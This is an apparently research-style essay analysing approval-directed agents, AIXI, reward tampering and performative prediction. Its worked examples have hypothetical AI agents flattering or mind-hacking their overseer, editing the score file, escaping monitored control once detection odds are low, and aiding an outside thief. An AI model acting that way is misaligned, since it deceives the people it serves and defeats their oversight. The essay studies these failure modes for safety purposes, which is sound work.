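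These objections don't apply to AIXI, because it maximises reward by definition. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) makes a related argument that doesn't depend on a reward channel. It argues that a sufficiently capable agent in a complex world tends to cause a catastrophe if it pursues any fixed objective about outcomes. It acknowledges that most known cases of agents exploiting a flawed objective have been harmless.

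Cohen and colleagues discuss short-sightedness as one possible way to avoid this problem. Holding up the paper takes time, and an agent that cares only about its next reward has little time to benefit from what it learns.

### AIXI with one step to plan

If m = k, so that AIXI plans only for the current cycle, its rule shrinks to

a_k = argmax_(a_k) Σ_(x_k) r_k · ξ(x_k).

This agent never starts the five-cycle break-in, because the next reward would be 0 instead of 0.7. In the discussion of his proposal, Christiano said that this makes a big difference, since a one-step AIXI would try to seize its rewards only if it could succeed within a single step. In the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen says that supervised learning could count as very short-sighted reinforcement learning that rewards predicting the label correctly.

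Some manipulation does fit into one step, however. The office assistant can send a glowing summary of its week in a single email. A step can also last a long time. A reader asked Christiano about an action that immediately cuts the connection to Hugh's terminal, then takes as long as necessary to gain control of the terminal and enter the top rating for itself. Hugh can enter a rating at any later time, so the learner might count all of this as the rating of one action.

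The same reader made a more direct objection. If some argument would make Hugh adopt alien values and give Arthur high ratings, wouldn't Arthur show it to him, for the same reason that a one-step AIXI would?

### Two ways to affect a rating

Christiano answered that Arthur's choice can affect the rating both by determining which action Hugh rates and by changing Hugh. A one-step AIXI considers both effects, while Arthur considers only the first.

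To write this down, let V(h, a) be the rating that action a gets when the overseer is in condition h, where h = 0 means not manipulated and h = 1 means manipulated. Let h(a) be the condition that action a puts him in. The one-step reward maximiser picks the action a that maximises

V(h(a), a).

The approval learner has a probability P(h) for each condition and picks the action that maximises

P(0) · V(0, a) + P(1) · V(1, a),

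with the same P(0) and P(1) for every action. The learner's forecast of what it will do affects these probabilities, which is what Christiano's remark in brackets was about. But they stay fixed while it compares its options.

Christiano illustrated this with two actions, X and Y. Taking X makes Hugh raise all his ratings by 0.2, but Hugh always rates Y 0.1 higher than X. For the office assistant, X could be sending the glowing summary and Y could be apologising to the supplier. Suppose the user would normally rate the summary 0.5 and the apology 0.6.

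| Action rated | User not manipulated (h = 0) | User has read the summary (h = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| X: send the summary | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Y: apologise | 0.6 | 0.8 |

If the assistant is a one-step reward maximiser, it expects a reward of 0.7 for sending the summary, because the user will have read the summary by the time she rates it. It expects 0.6 for apologising, because she would rate the apology without having read the summary, so it sends the summary.

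If it is an approval learner and gives a probability p to her having read the summary, its predictions are

send the summary: 0.5 + 0.2p

apologise: 0.6 + 0.2p

and it apologises whatever p is. At p = 0.9 the predictions are 0.68 and 0.78, and at p = 0 they are 0.5 and 0.6. The learner knows perfectly well that the summary would raise its ratings. But the increase appears in both predictions and makes no difference to which is higher.

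The 0.8 in the table is the rating that a user who has just read the summary would give to an apology the assistant didn't make. The approval learner needs this rating, so Christiano's proposal requires Hugh to rate some actions that Arthur didn't take. A one-step maximiser doesn't need it, because no action leads to it.

The same cancellation happens whenever the manipulation adds an equal amount to every rating, and also in the more extreme case where the assistant might edit the file so that every action gets a 1. In that case V(1, a) is 1 for all actions, and the learner's prediction for action a is P(1) + P(0) · V(0, a). As long as P(0) is above zero, this ranks the actions as the unmanipulated user would. Editing the file therefore gets no credit for its effect on the ratings, and would rank highly only if the user approved of it for some other reason.

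The cancellation fails if the manipulated overseer approves of manipulation in particular, because then the learner's choice can depend on p. Christiano conceded this to the reader who made the alien argument. He put less weight on the choice rule than on two other protections against a one-step attack: making the available actions so small that a single one is unlikely to amount to an attack, and having Hugh rate each action as though it hadn't happened.

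### When the forecast depends on the action

The approval learner's result depends entirely on using the same P(h) for every action. Suppose it asks a slightly different question about each one: "If I take this action, what rating will it get?" Its prediction for action a is then

P(0 | a) · V(0, a) + P(1 | a) · V(1, a),

where P(h | a) is the probability of condition h given that the learner takes a. If the assistant sends the summary, the user reads it, so P(1 | X) = 1 and the prediction is 0.7. If it apologises, she has no summary to read, so P(1 | Y) = 0 and the prediction is 0.6. These are the one-step maximiser's numbers, and the assistant sends the summary.

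A designer could easily build this version by accident. Suppose the assistant's records cover ten days when it sent a summary and got 0.7, and ten when it apologised and got 0.6. Averaging each action's ratings as before, with one imaginary rating of 0.5, gives 0.68 for the summary and 0.59 for the apology. The assistant has only learned from labels and picked the action with the highest predicted rating, but it still flatters the user. Every rating in its records was for the action it had just taken, so each average includes that action's effect on her.

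Suppose that on each of the twenty days she also rated the action the assistant didn't take. According to the table, she would have given 0.8 to an apology on the summary days and 0.5 to a summary on the apology days. With these ratings included, the averages are 0.60 for the summary and 0.69 for the apology, and the assistant apologises. Both averages now cover the same twenty days, so they include the effect of the summary equally.

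Christiano's contrast with AIXI therefore holds only if the learner does more than predict ratings and plan one step ahead. It must also use the same forecast of the overseer's condition for every action it compares, and it won't learn to do this from ordinary records of rated behaviour.

### Judging plans by present standards

Researchers had already found another way to keep an agent from gaining by changing its judge, which is to have the agent evaluate its plans with its current reward function (RF). Everitt, Hutter and colleagues call this "current-RF optimization" in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They think Jürgen Schmidhuber may have been the first to propose it, in 2007, for agents that can rewrite their own code.

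An ordinary agent maximises the sum of R(S_t; Θ_t), where S_t is the state of the world at step t and Θ_t is the reward function in force at that step. If the agent can change the function, it can raise the sum by making later versions give higher rewards. At step k, a current-RF agent instead maximises the sum of R(S_t; Θ_k). It still predicts future states, but it scores them all with the function in force at step k, so making later functions give higher rewards does not raise the sum.

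Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its designers want diamonds, but its reward function initially rewards rocks. If the agent visits the user, she corrects the function. The agent can also step on tiles that change the function directly. An ordinary reward maximiser changes the function to reward both rocks and diamonds, then collects both.

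A current-RF agent has no reason to make its reward function more generous, but it has a reason to keep the function unchanged if it takes into account that a correction would change its later behaviour. It then avoids the user and goes on gathering rocks. Everitt and colleagues therefore describe a version that plans as though it would always follow its present function. This version doesn't avoid the user or touch the tiles, and it gathers diamonds once she has corrected its function. The proof assumes that the reward function has no direct effect on the world, and that each reward depends on the state and not on the function in force at the time.

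Like a current-RF agent, the approval learner ignores an action's effect on the judge and counts its effect on what the judge evaluates. But a current-RF agent plans many steps ahead and always uses its present judge, while the approval learner rates a single action and averages over the conditions its judge might be in.

Judging by present standards also makes it harder to learn better ones. *Value learners and wireheading* gives the example of a drone that can bring a sandwich to its owner's home or workplace. If the drone thinks she is equally likely to want it at either place, it assigns each destination a value of 0.5. It also assigns only 0.5 to asking her first and then going where she says, because it would still score the trip by what it believed before she answered.

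*Learning What to Value* (Dewey, 2011) proposed an agent that is uncertain which utility function is correct, and judges each possible future by the beliefs about utility it would hold in that future. A drone designed this way would ask her where to go, and if she says "home", going home is then worth nearly 1. However, the drone's actions can influence those beliefs. If it counts her answer as evidence no matter how it got that answer, and her home is nearer, it gains by talking her into saying "home". *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* defines a learning process as "unriggable" when the agent can't steer it towards a reward function that is easier to satisfy. Arthur's learning process can be riggable, since his actions can change the ratings, but his choice rule is meant to give him no credit for rigging it.

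A fixed reward function doesn't solve the delusion box problem either. If the function scores camera images, the agent can show the camera a picture. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* proposes computing utility from the agent's model of the world instead of from its inputs, so that a picture of a diamond doesn't count as a diamond. This requires an accurate model, but the paper argues that an agent with an inaccurate one has simpler problems anyway, such as mistaking a pistol for a hair dryer.

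In 2018 Abram Demski distinguished an easy and a hard problem of wireheading (an agent taking control of its own reward). In the easy problem, an agent that tries to maximise a predicted reward, as AIXI does, has an incentive to take over whatever produces the reward. Judging plans with the present utility function removes that incentive. The hard problem arises when the utility function refers to what a human wants. Somebody then has to define "how much the human likes the plan", and the agent can usually manipulate whatever the definition refers to. In the example from Uesato and colleagues, the system could make its user easier to satisfy without changing its own utility function.

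Demski presents approval-directed agents as a way around the hard problem, because a human evaluates each action, including any attempt to change her standards. But he also questions how such an agent could compete with agents that plan ahead, and whether anyone can trust the learned model of the human's evaluations. The office assistant apologised to the supplier because it predicted all four ratings in the table correctly, but its fifty examples may not include any rating of an apology by a user who has just read a glowing summary.

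## How the learner's forecast of its own action can bring manipulation back

An argument that takes over Hugh's mind might leave him approving of agents that show people such arguments, whereas the glowing summary raised both ratings equally. When a reader raised this case, Christiano replied with an example in which Arthur has only two actions: HACK, which takes over Hugh's mind, and NULL, which does nothing.

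He gave no numbers, but suppose these are the four ratings:

| Action rated | Unhacked Hugh (h = 0) | Hacked Hugh (h = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| NULL | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| HACK | 0.1 | 1.0 |

If the learner takes the action NULL, Hugh, the overseer, stays unhacked and rates NULL 0.9. If it takes HACK, Hugh is hacked and rates HACK 1.0. Each version of Hugh prefers the action that leads to that version, but a one-step reward maximiser compares these two ratings, so it chooses HACK.

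### A forecast that tips the choice

Let p be Arthur's probability that it will take HACK. Nothing else in the example can hack Hugh, so p is also the probability that hacked Hugh will do the rating. Arthur's predictions are

NULL: (1 − p) · 0.9 + p · 0.2 = 0.9 − 0.7p

HACK: (1 − p) · 0.1 + p · 1.0 = 0.1 + 0.9p

If Arthur is 90% sure that it will take NULL, it predicts a rating of 0.83 for NULL and 0.19 for HACK, so it takes NULL. If it is 90% sure that it will take HACK, it predicts 0.27 for NULL and 0.91 for HACK, so it takes HACK. If it thinks the two actions are equally likely, it predicts 0.55 for both.

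For any four ratings, Arthur hacks if

(1 − p) · V(0, HACK) + p · V(1, HACK) > (1 − p) · V(0, NULL) + p · V(1, NULL).

Write A for V(0, NULL) − V(0, HACK), which is how strongly unhacked Hugh prefers NULL. Write B for V(1, HACK) − V(1, NULL), which is how strongly hacked Hugh prefers HACK. The condition is then p · B > (1 − p) · A, and when A and B are both positive, Arthur hacks once p exceeds

p* = A / (A + B).

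In the example, A and B are both 0.8, so the threshold is 0.5. If hacked Hugh doesn't prefer HACK, then B is zero or negative, and no forecast makes HACK the better choice.

Christiano also concluded that Arthur hacks only if P(hack) is high enough. The formula in his comment swaps the two probabilities, so P(hack) multiplies the ratings of unhacked Hugh. Read literally, it implies that Arthur would hack when it was confident that it wouldn't. This contradicts his conclusion, so the swap is almost certainly a mistake.

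Two forecasts in this example are self-fulfilling. If Arthur is certain that it won't hack, it takes NULL, and if it is certain that it will, it takes HACK. A forecast of exactly 0.5 for hacking could also be accurate, because the two actions then tie and Arthur could toss a coin. But this forecast is unstable. At 0.51 Arthur prefers HACK and takes it every time, so a forecast based on its behaviour moves up to 1. At 0.49 it prefers NULL, and the forecast moves down to 0.

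Arthur can also hack in cases where the one-step reward maximiser wouldn't. Suppose hacked Hugh is gloomy, giving HACK only 0.3 and NULL still 0.2. The maximiser compares 0.9 with 0.3 and doesn't hack. Arthur's threshold for hacking rises to 0.8 / 0.9, or 89%, but if it is certain that it will hack, it compares 0.2 with 0.3 and hacks. It gets a rating of 0.3 when it could have had 0.9, because it is predicting the ratings of the Hugh it expects to have, not seeking the higher rating.

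Milder manipulation can have a much lower threshold than mind control, because an overseer may barely object to it in advance. The office user rated the summary 0.5 and the apology 0.6, so A is only 0.1. Suppose reading the summary persuades her that such summaries are essential, and she then rates the summary 0.9 and the apology 0.6. B is now 0.3 and the threshold is 0.25. An assistant that predicts a 30% chance of sending the summary will send it.

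Hugh has some control over the threshold. If he rates NULL 1 and HACK 0, then A is 1. B can't be more than 1 on this scale, so the threshold can't fall below 0.5. This limit holds only if the file rejects ratings outside the scale. If hacked Hugh could give HACK a rating of 1,000, the threshold would drop below one in a thousand, and Arthur would hack even if it thought there was only a one in a thousand chance that it would.

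Another remedy is to set p to 0 in the formula, whatever Arthur really expects, so that only the present Hugh's judgement counts. In *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, Byrnes argues that people sometimes do something similar. His example is Alex, who admires a very honest man and wants his praise. Alex could win it by tricking the man into thinking him honest, but he imagines the man as he is now being appalled by the plan, and this counts against it. Byrnes allows that Alex might go ahead anyway, for other reasons. Arthur could copy Alex only if its model separates the present Hugh's ratings from those of a manipulated Hugh, and the examples it learns from aren't labelled with which Hugh supplied them.

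### An escape that comes true because Arthur expects it

Hugh can rate any earlier step, so whoever controls the score file next year can rate what Arthur does today. Christiano thought this made the problem considerably worse. Arthur might expect its later self to escape from Hugh's control, take over the file and enter high ratings for everything that helped it escape. It would then predict high ratings for actions that help it escape and start taking them today, so the escape would happen because Arthur expected it.

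Suppose an escape takes ten steps. At each one, Hugh would give 0.9 for stopping and 0.1 for going on, while an escaped Arthur would enter 0 for stopping and 1 for going on. Let q be the probability that the escape eventually succeeds. Arthur goes on if

(1 − q) · 0.1 + q · 1 > (1 − q) · 0.9 + q · 0,

which means that q must exceed 0.8 / 1.8, or 44%.

If Arthur expects to stop, then q is 0 and it stops. If it expects to take all ten steps, q depends on the security of the office. If each step has a 95% chance of going unnoticed, all ten go unnoticed with probability 60%, which is above the threshold, so the forecast of escape is self-fulfilling. If each step has only a 90% chance, that probability falls to 35%, and Arthur stops at the first step even if it expects to continue. Security that is far from perfect can therefore rule out the bad forecast, but it has to work early. If Arthur has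 already got through three steps by accident, the remaining seven, at 90% each, go unnoticed with probability 48%, which is above the threshold.

It isn't obvious why an escaped Arthur would enter those ratings. Entering a rating is itself an action, so Arthur does it only if it predicts that the action will be rated highly. That high rating would have to come from the entries Arthur is about to make. Christiano described this belief as an endless regress, in which Arthur will kill Hugh and reward itself for killing Hugh and rewarding itself, and so on. Nothing in the regress leads Arthur to adopt the belief in the first place. Christiano concluded that Arthur has no built-in incentive to take over, although it could create one for itself.

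An outsider can start the manipulation, because an outsider has their own motives. Christiano came to see outsiders as the main vulnerability. His original text on Arbital already warned that an outsider's ratings could affect Arthur, the learner, as soon as it expected them, before anyone had entered them. In the worst case, the resulting change in Arthur's behaviour would give the outsider the access needed to enter them.

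Suppose a thief wants the office's bank details and, once in control of the file, would give 1 to every action that had helped and 0 to the alternatives. Hugh rates helping 0.1 and refusing 0.9, so helping again has the higher expected rating only if the thief's chance of gaining control is above 44%. If that chance is 70% with the assistant's help and 10% without it, then whichever action the assistant forecasts will have the higher expected rating, so "I will help" and "I will refuse" are both self-fulfilling forecasts.

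If the thief could succeed half the time without any help, the assistant helps even if it began by expecting to refuse, so a forecast of refusing no longer makes itself come true. This can't happen with Arthur's forecast of its own hacking, because as long as unhacked Hugh prefers NULL, a forecast of no hacking always comes true. The assistant only has to expect the thief to win, so the thief doesn't have to bribe or even contact it.

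Hugh could accept ratings only until the end of each day, which would give an outsider much less time to manipulate them. But he would also lose late corrections, such as the lower rating the office user gave after finding the duplicate payment on her bank statement a week later.

Ratings that look right do little to protect against a patient outsider. Anyone who gained influence over the ratings through an error would have a motive to approve of whatever looked reasonable to Hugh, so that he wouldn't notice the error and fix it. Christiano's list includes two outsiders that might not exist. Arthur could come to believe that it lives in a simulation whose owner wants to steer its behaviour. Or the simplest explanation for the ratings so far could be a program that imitates Hugh in order to influence Arthur later. Christiano thought most of these cases were obscure but worth remembering, and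 he expected the examples-only version to be especially prone to them.

### What settles the forecast

Christiano found it hard to tell which of the forecasts Arthur would reach. He thought lower-level parts of the agent would resolve the ambiguity, but he didn't specify those parts. Machine learning researchers have since studied the same kind of loop in other settings.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, call a prediction performative if it influences what it predicts. In their example, a bank predicts that a borrower may default, so it charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. They call a model performatively stable if it is the best predictor of the outcomes that result from using it, so retraining it on those outcomes returns the same model. Arthur's forecasts of 0 and 1 are stable in this sense.

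Suppose Arthur re-estimates p from its own record each month, and the effect of a hack wears off before the next step. If p starts at 0.4, Arthur takes NULL all month and its next forecast is 0, but if p starts at 0.6, it hacks all month and its next forecast is 1. With no record, Arthur might start from 0.5 and choose at random, and that first choice could determine whether it hacks from then on.

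Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point, wherever it starts, if the measure of error is suitably well behaved and the world doesn't react too strongly to the prediction. When the model forecasts one probability and minimises squared error, the second condition means that a change in the forecast must produce a smaller change in how often the event happens. Arthur breaks this condition at p = 0.5, where a tiny change in the forecast switches Arthur from never hacking to always hacking.

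A less decisive agent would satisfy the condition. Let d be the predicted rating of HACK minus that of NULL, and let the agent hack with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−k · d)),

where a larger k makes it stick more closely to the higher prediction. In the example d is 1.6p − 0.8. If k is 2, there is exactly one stable forecast and retraining always finds it, but that forecast is 0.5, so the agent hacks half the time. If k is 10, there are two stable forecasts again. At one of them the agent hacks about 0.03% of the time, and at the other about 99.97%. So making the agent less sensitive to its forecast removes the ambiguity but also removes the harmless outcome.

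Predictions can be self-defeating as well as self-fulfilling, as the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) notes. Suppose the office user would enjoy a summary, but finds after reading it that she didn't need it. Before reading, she rates the summary 0.8 and the apology 0.6. Afterwards, she rates them 0.3 and 0.6. The assistant will then send the summary if it expects to apologise, and apologise if it expects to send the summary. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least one half and 1 otherwise. Repeated retraining then alternates between 1 and 0 forever.

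There can also be far too many self-confirming forecasts. In *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026), a simple text model retrains repeatedly on its own output. Even with only two symbols, a continuum of distributions reproduce themselves, with either symbol at any frequency from 0 to 1. Similarly, if a learner predicted its actions from its record and then imitated the prediction, and it had manipulated its overseer 30% of the time, it would keep doing so 30% of the time. Arthur has fewer self-confirming forecasts because it compares ratings before it acts.

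*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that an algorithm converges to stability if its average disadvantage against the best fixed model, chosen in hindsight, shrinks to zero. Many standard algorithms have this property, so a learner needs no special design to reach a stable point. But a stable point can be very bad, as in the case of Arthur's 0.3 rating from gloomy Hugh. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) describes a case in which methods designed to find stable points converge to the point with the *largest* expected error.

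### Why accurate predictions don't help

Rewarding Arthur for accurate predictions would not push it towards the harmless forecast, because either forecast, 0 or 1, is exactly right once Arthur acts on it.

Scoring forecasts for accuracy can even reward a false one. Perdomo and colleagues use a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. For example, a coin might land heads 70% of the time, plus a fifth of the amount by which the forecast exceeds 50%. A forecast of 75% is stable because it adds five points to the 70%, which makes the forecast correct. Yet a forecast of 83% has a lower expected squared error (0.183 against 0.188), although the coin then lands heads only 77% of the time. The higher forecast makes the coin easier to predict, and this reduces the expected error by more than the forecast's inaccuracy adds.

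Replacing squared error with another strictly proper scoring rule doesn't remove the problem. Under a strictly proper rule, a forecaster who can't affect the event does best by stating its true probability. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023) proves that for every such rule there are cases where the best-scoring prediction doesn't confirm itself, even when the world dampens the forecast's influence and only one prediction would confirm itself. If the scoring rule is smooth and the way the world responds to forecasts is drawn at random from a reasonable distribution, the best-scoring prediction almost surely doesn't confirm itself.

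*Performative Prediction*, a later review of the field (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), says a predictor can do well by learning the pattern that is there or by steering people towards one that is easier to predict. For Arthur, steering could mean hacking Hugh. Hugh normally has moods and changes his mind, so he is harder to predict than he would be if he were hacked and always gave HACK a 1. If training scores Arthur's rating predictions over a period long enough to include Arthur's effects on Hugh, it favours the version of Arthur that hacked him.

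Hugh wouldn't discover this by comparing predicted ratings with the entries in the file, because if Arthur is certain that it will hack Hugh, its predictions come true every day. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows how to find predictors that shape outcomes while making predictions that are computationally indistinguishable from the true outcomes. It also discusses whether such predictors are valuable.

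### When the training process rewards steering

Whether a learner exploits its influence can depend on how developers train it, even when the score it receives stays the same. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, studied learners that can change their own future data. An incentive is present, in their terms, if the behaviour would improve the learner's score. It is hidden if the learner wouldn't learn the behaviour however long it trained. Christiano's claim about Arthur is roughly that the choice rule hides an incentive to manipulate. (Krueger and colleagues point out that hiding an incentive doesn't forbid the behaviour, which can still happen by accident.)

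In the first of two very small tests, a learner predicts two random numbers that average zero, so its best honest predictions are 0 and 0. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other will be exactly 0 on the next step. The false prediction adds a little over 0.25 to the expected squared error and removes all the later error on the other number. A learner trained in the ordinary way, by adjusting its predictions to reduce the current error, learned to predict zeros.

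The second test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always increases the immediate reward by 0.5 and reduces the reward on the next step by 1. An agent that maximizes only its immediate reward should always defect, and in this test defecting counts as a pass. Agents trained in the ordinary way passed almost every time.

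Krueger and colleagues then added an outer loop called population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and, at regular intervals, replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Each learner was still trained to maximize only its current score. Yet in large populations the learners often failed both tests, because those that had acted to raise their later scores were scoring higher when the outer loop compared them. Larger populations and more frequent comparisons led to more failures.

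Developers create something similar when they try several versions of an assistant and keep the one with the best ratings. Suppose they run twenty copies of Arthur, and some settle on NULL and others on HACK. The NULL copies average 0.9 and the HACK copies average 1.0, so the developers keep a copy that hacks. They have compared the two actions as a one-step reward maximiser would, although no copy of Arthur does so. They would at least reject copies that hacked gloomy Hugh, because those copies would be rated only 0.3.

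The outer loop caused failures even when it compared the agents after every step, although comparing them that often can't reward long-term investment. Krueger and colleagues suspected that the outer loop was responding to a correlation. An agent that is cooperating now probably cooperated a moment ago, so its reward is probably higher. They checked this using Q-learning without an outer loop. Q-learning estimates a value for each action from the rewards that followed it, and they set it to count only the next reward. In three of five runs, the agent still cooperated about 80 to 90% of the time.

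The table shows how this can happen. If both previous moves are equally common, defecting averages 0 and cooperating averages −0.5, so the agent should defect. But an agent that tends to repeat itself mostly defects after defecting, which yields −0.5, and cooperates after cooperating, which yields 0. If it saw only those cases, cooperating would look better. The office assistant's averages had the same fault when all its ratings were for actions it had just taken.

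As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues moved the learners between copies of the environment at every step, so that each learner's investment benefited whichever learner came next. An office could do this by rotating assistants between users. The rotation reduced failures to nearly the ordinary level in both tests, but with ten learners and a comparison at every step, the agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

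It didn't work in a larger simulation of a news site, where showing people an article increased their interest in its topic, and people who disliked what they saw used the site less. With the outer loop, the recommender became accurate faster, but it also changed its readers' interests and the mix of readers faster. Within a few hundred steps, usually only one type of reader was left. The simulation's design guaranteed some drift, so the experiment measures only how much the outer loop added. Among recommenders with accuracy below 60%, those trained with the outer loop caused less drift than those trained without it. The extra drift appeared only above 60%, so a developer who tested only weak versions would have missed it.

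### Where a language model's forecast might start

If a language model played Arthur's part, its first forecast of itself would probably come from its training text. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) finds that language models' predictions about their own behaviour are generic, and fit a shared picture of AI assistants learned from text better than they fit any private knowledge of the particular model. Showing a model a record of its past behaviour improved its predictions, but a different model given the same record predicted the first model's behaviour at least as well. If this holds for manipulation too, a model trained on a lot of text about manipulative AI might start with a higher p than its own behaviour would justify, which could put it above the threshold.

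Training the model to know itself better runs into the same loop. *Strangers to Themselves* reports training four models on records of their own measured behaviour. The models learned to predict that behaviour, but the training also changed it, so a model could score well by describing what it used to do. A developer could measure the new behaviour and train again until the forecast and the behaviour agreed. The forecast would then confirm itself, but it could as easily be Arthur's 1 as its 0.

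## How an agent can model itself, and which decision theory its choices then follow

Whether Arthur hacks depends on its forecast of its own action. An agent that makes this forecast by modelling itself can become too certain to evaluate the alternatives. If Arthur is certain that it will take NULL, for example, then to find the probability of an outcome given HACK, it must divide the probability of HACK and that outcome occurring together by the probability of HACK, and both are zero.

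*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) rules this out by requiring "a grain of uncertainty", which means the agent must give every possible history of actions and observations a probability above zero. One hypothesis on which everything happens at random, including the agent's own behaviour, is enough to meet this requirement. But the agent's predictions may still be useless. If the random hypothesis is the only one on which Arthur ever hacks, Arthur expects random ratings after a hack and predicts an average of 0.5 for HACK, whatever Hugh thinks of it. *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) lists as an open problem what happens when learning drives an action's probability very close to zero. Christiano's rule is less vulnerable to this because it relies on predicting how Hugh would rate HACK, not what would follow from taking it.

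A complete self-model would also have to contain itself. If every program could predict its own output, somebody could write one that predicts its output and then does the opposite. AIXI avoids the problem because it doesn't predict its own actions. Its formula assumes that it will take the best action at every later step. Hutter suggested treating the agent's actions as random variables instead, like its observations. But Wyeth explains that AIXI learns patterns that a program could produce, and no program can produce AIXI's own actions. So nothing guarantees that it would learn to predict itself.

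### Replacing planning with self-prediction

Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023), define an agent called Self-AIXI that learns what it tends to do. It considers many candidate policies, where a policy π is a rule that gives each action a probability after any history h. Its forecast of its next action is a weighted average over them:

ζ(a | h) = Σ_π ω(π | h) · π(a | h)

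The weight ω(π | h) is the agent's probability that π describes its own behaviour. After each action, the agent multiplies every policy's weight by the probability that policy gave the action, then rescales the weights so they add up to 1. If one policy gave the action 0.8 and another gave it 0.2, the odds shift by a factor of four in favour of the first.

Self-AIXI then takes the action

a = argmax_a Q(h, a),

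where Q(h, a) is the total reward it expects if it takes a now and ζ chooses all its later actions. Later rewards count for less, by a factor γ per step. Self-AIXI uses the same mixture of possible environments as AIXI, but where AIXI assumes that its later actions will be the best ones, Self-AIXI predicts what they will be.

This matters for the break-in that AIXI preferred when it had 100 cycles left, which earns nothing for five cycles and then a reward of 1 per cycle for 95. Self-AIXI takes the first step only if it thinks it may take the other four. Suppose it assigns probability c to carrying on, and otherwise expects to return to work at 0.7 per cycle for the remaining 99 cycles. Without discounting, the first step is worth 95c + 69.3(1 − c), and honest work is worth 70. The agent starts breaking in if c is above 2.7%, and each further step gives it more reason to expect that it will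 take the next.

Catt and colleagues set out to prove that Self-AIXI eventually does as well as AIXI. As the self-model becomes accurate, the best available action is worth hardly more than the action the model predicts. If changing a single action wouldn't help in any situation, the whole policy is optimal. The proof assumes that Self-AIXI's own policy is among its candidate policies, and that a condition Catt and colleagues call "sensible off-policy" holds.

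The condition concerns the agent's shortfall, which is how far its expected reward falls below the best possible. Roughly, the average shortfall after the most damaging action must be less than 1/γ times the average shortfall after the action the agent actually takes. If γ is 0.99, the first can be up to about 1% larger than the second. Catt and colleagues conjectured that the condition holds except in some exotic cases.

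Wyeth objects that this comes close to assuming the conclusion, and gives the example of an agent on an island. The agent swims very well and wants to reach the next island, but once in the water it could also choose to sink. Suppose arriving is worth 1, staying put 0.5 and drowning 0. AIXI jumps in, because it plans to swim. Self-AIXI jumps only if it assigns a probability above 0.5 to swimming once it is in the water. If it starts with a probability of 0.4, it stays on the island and never gets the evidence that would correct its forecast. Arthur's forecasts of 0 and 1 were accurate once Arthur acted on them, but this forecast is false.

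Meulemans and colleagues have since disproved the conjecture. They construct an environment and a prior for which Self-AIXI never converges to the policy that is best by its own beliefs. The prior favours hypotheses that are simple to express in an unlucky choice of programming language. Planning a few steps ahead doesn't solve the problem, because they can construct such a case for any fixed number of steps.

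### Reflective oracles and random actions

The other requirement, that Self-AIXI's policy be among its own candidates, was easier to meet. In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024) use a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the oracle. A typical question is whether a program outputs 1 with probability above one half. If the probability is exactly one half, the oracle may answer at random.

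This freedom prevents a contradiction in the case of the program that does the opposite of its own prediction. The program asks the oracle whether the program will probably output 1, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. The oracle answers yes half the time, so the program outputs 1 half the time, and neither answer is wrong.

Wyeth and colleagues prove that a program with access to the oracle can implement a version of Self-AIXI. No computer can run such an oracle exactly, but for some oracles a program can get closer and closer to the right answers, though it can never compute how close it is. Wyeth and colleagues didn't try to prove that the "sensible off-policy" condition holds. Wyeth later offered a simpler convergence result for agents that almost trust themselves to follow their policy, but has since marked the proof as broken.

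Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, removed the condition by making Self-AIXI act at random now and then. On the island, the agent sometimes jumps by accident, usually swims, and corrects its self-model. If an agent has two actions and picks one at random 10% of the time, it takes each action at least 5% of the time, so any given run of five actions has a chance of at least one in 3.2 million. Over an unlimited lifetime, that is enough for Kim and Lee to prove that the agent's expected reward ends up within a small margin of the best possible. The margin depends on how often the agent acts at random. They still need the agent's policy to be among its candidates, and they too use reflective oracles for that.

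Random actions can be harmful, however. The swimmer sometimes sinks, and if Arthur acted at random 10% of the time, it would choose HACK 5% of the time, no matter how low Hugh rated that action. Catt and colleagues had deliberately proved a weaker kind of optimality, partly because agents that meet certain stricter standards are certain to die.

All of these agents maximise reward, and being able to predict themselves consistently doesn't necessarily make them safe. If Self-AIXI does converge to AIXI's behaviour, it will also break into the score file whenever it expects that to increase its reward. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (Hayashi and Takahashi, 2025) argues that it would tend to seek power, both to secure its rewards and to keep its options open, although this argument relies on the original convergence claim. Catt and colleagues say Self-AIXI has one advantage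 over AIXI because people could examine its self-model separately. In principle, an inspector could see how likely the agent thinks it is to attempt a break-in. They add that this advantage disappears if the self-model is a black box, as a large neural network would be.

### When an action is also evidence

An agent that is uncertain about itself can learn something from its own choices, and decision theorists disagree about whether it should take this into account when choosing. The standard test case is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000. An opaque box holds $1,000,000 if a predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both. The predictor is right 90% of the time and has already filled the boxes.

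Evidential decision theory recommends the action that would be the best news. Taking one box is strong evidence that the million is there, so its expected value is 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000. Taking both is worth 0.1 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $101,000. An evidential decision theorist therefore takes one box.

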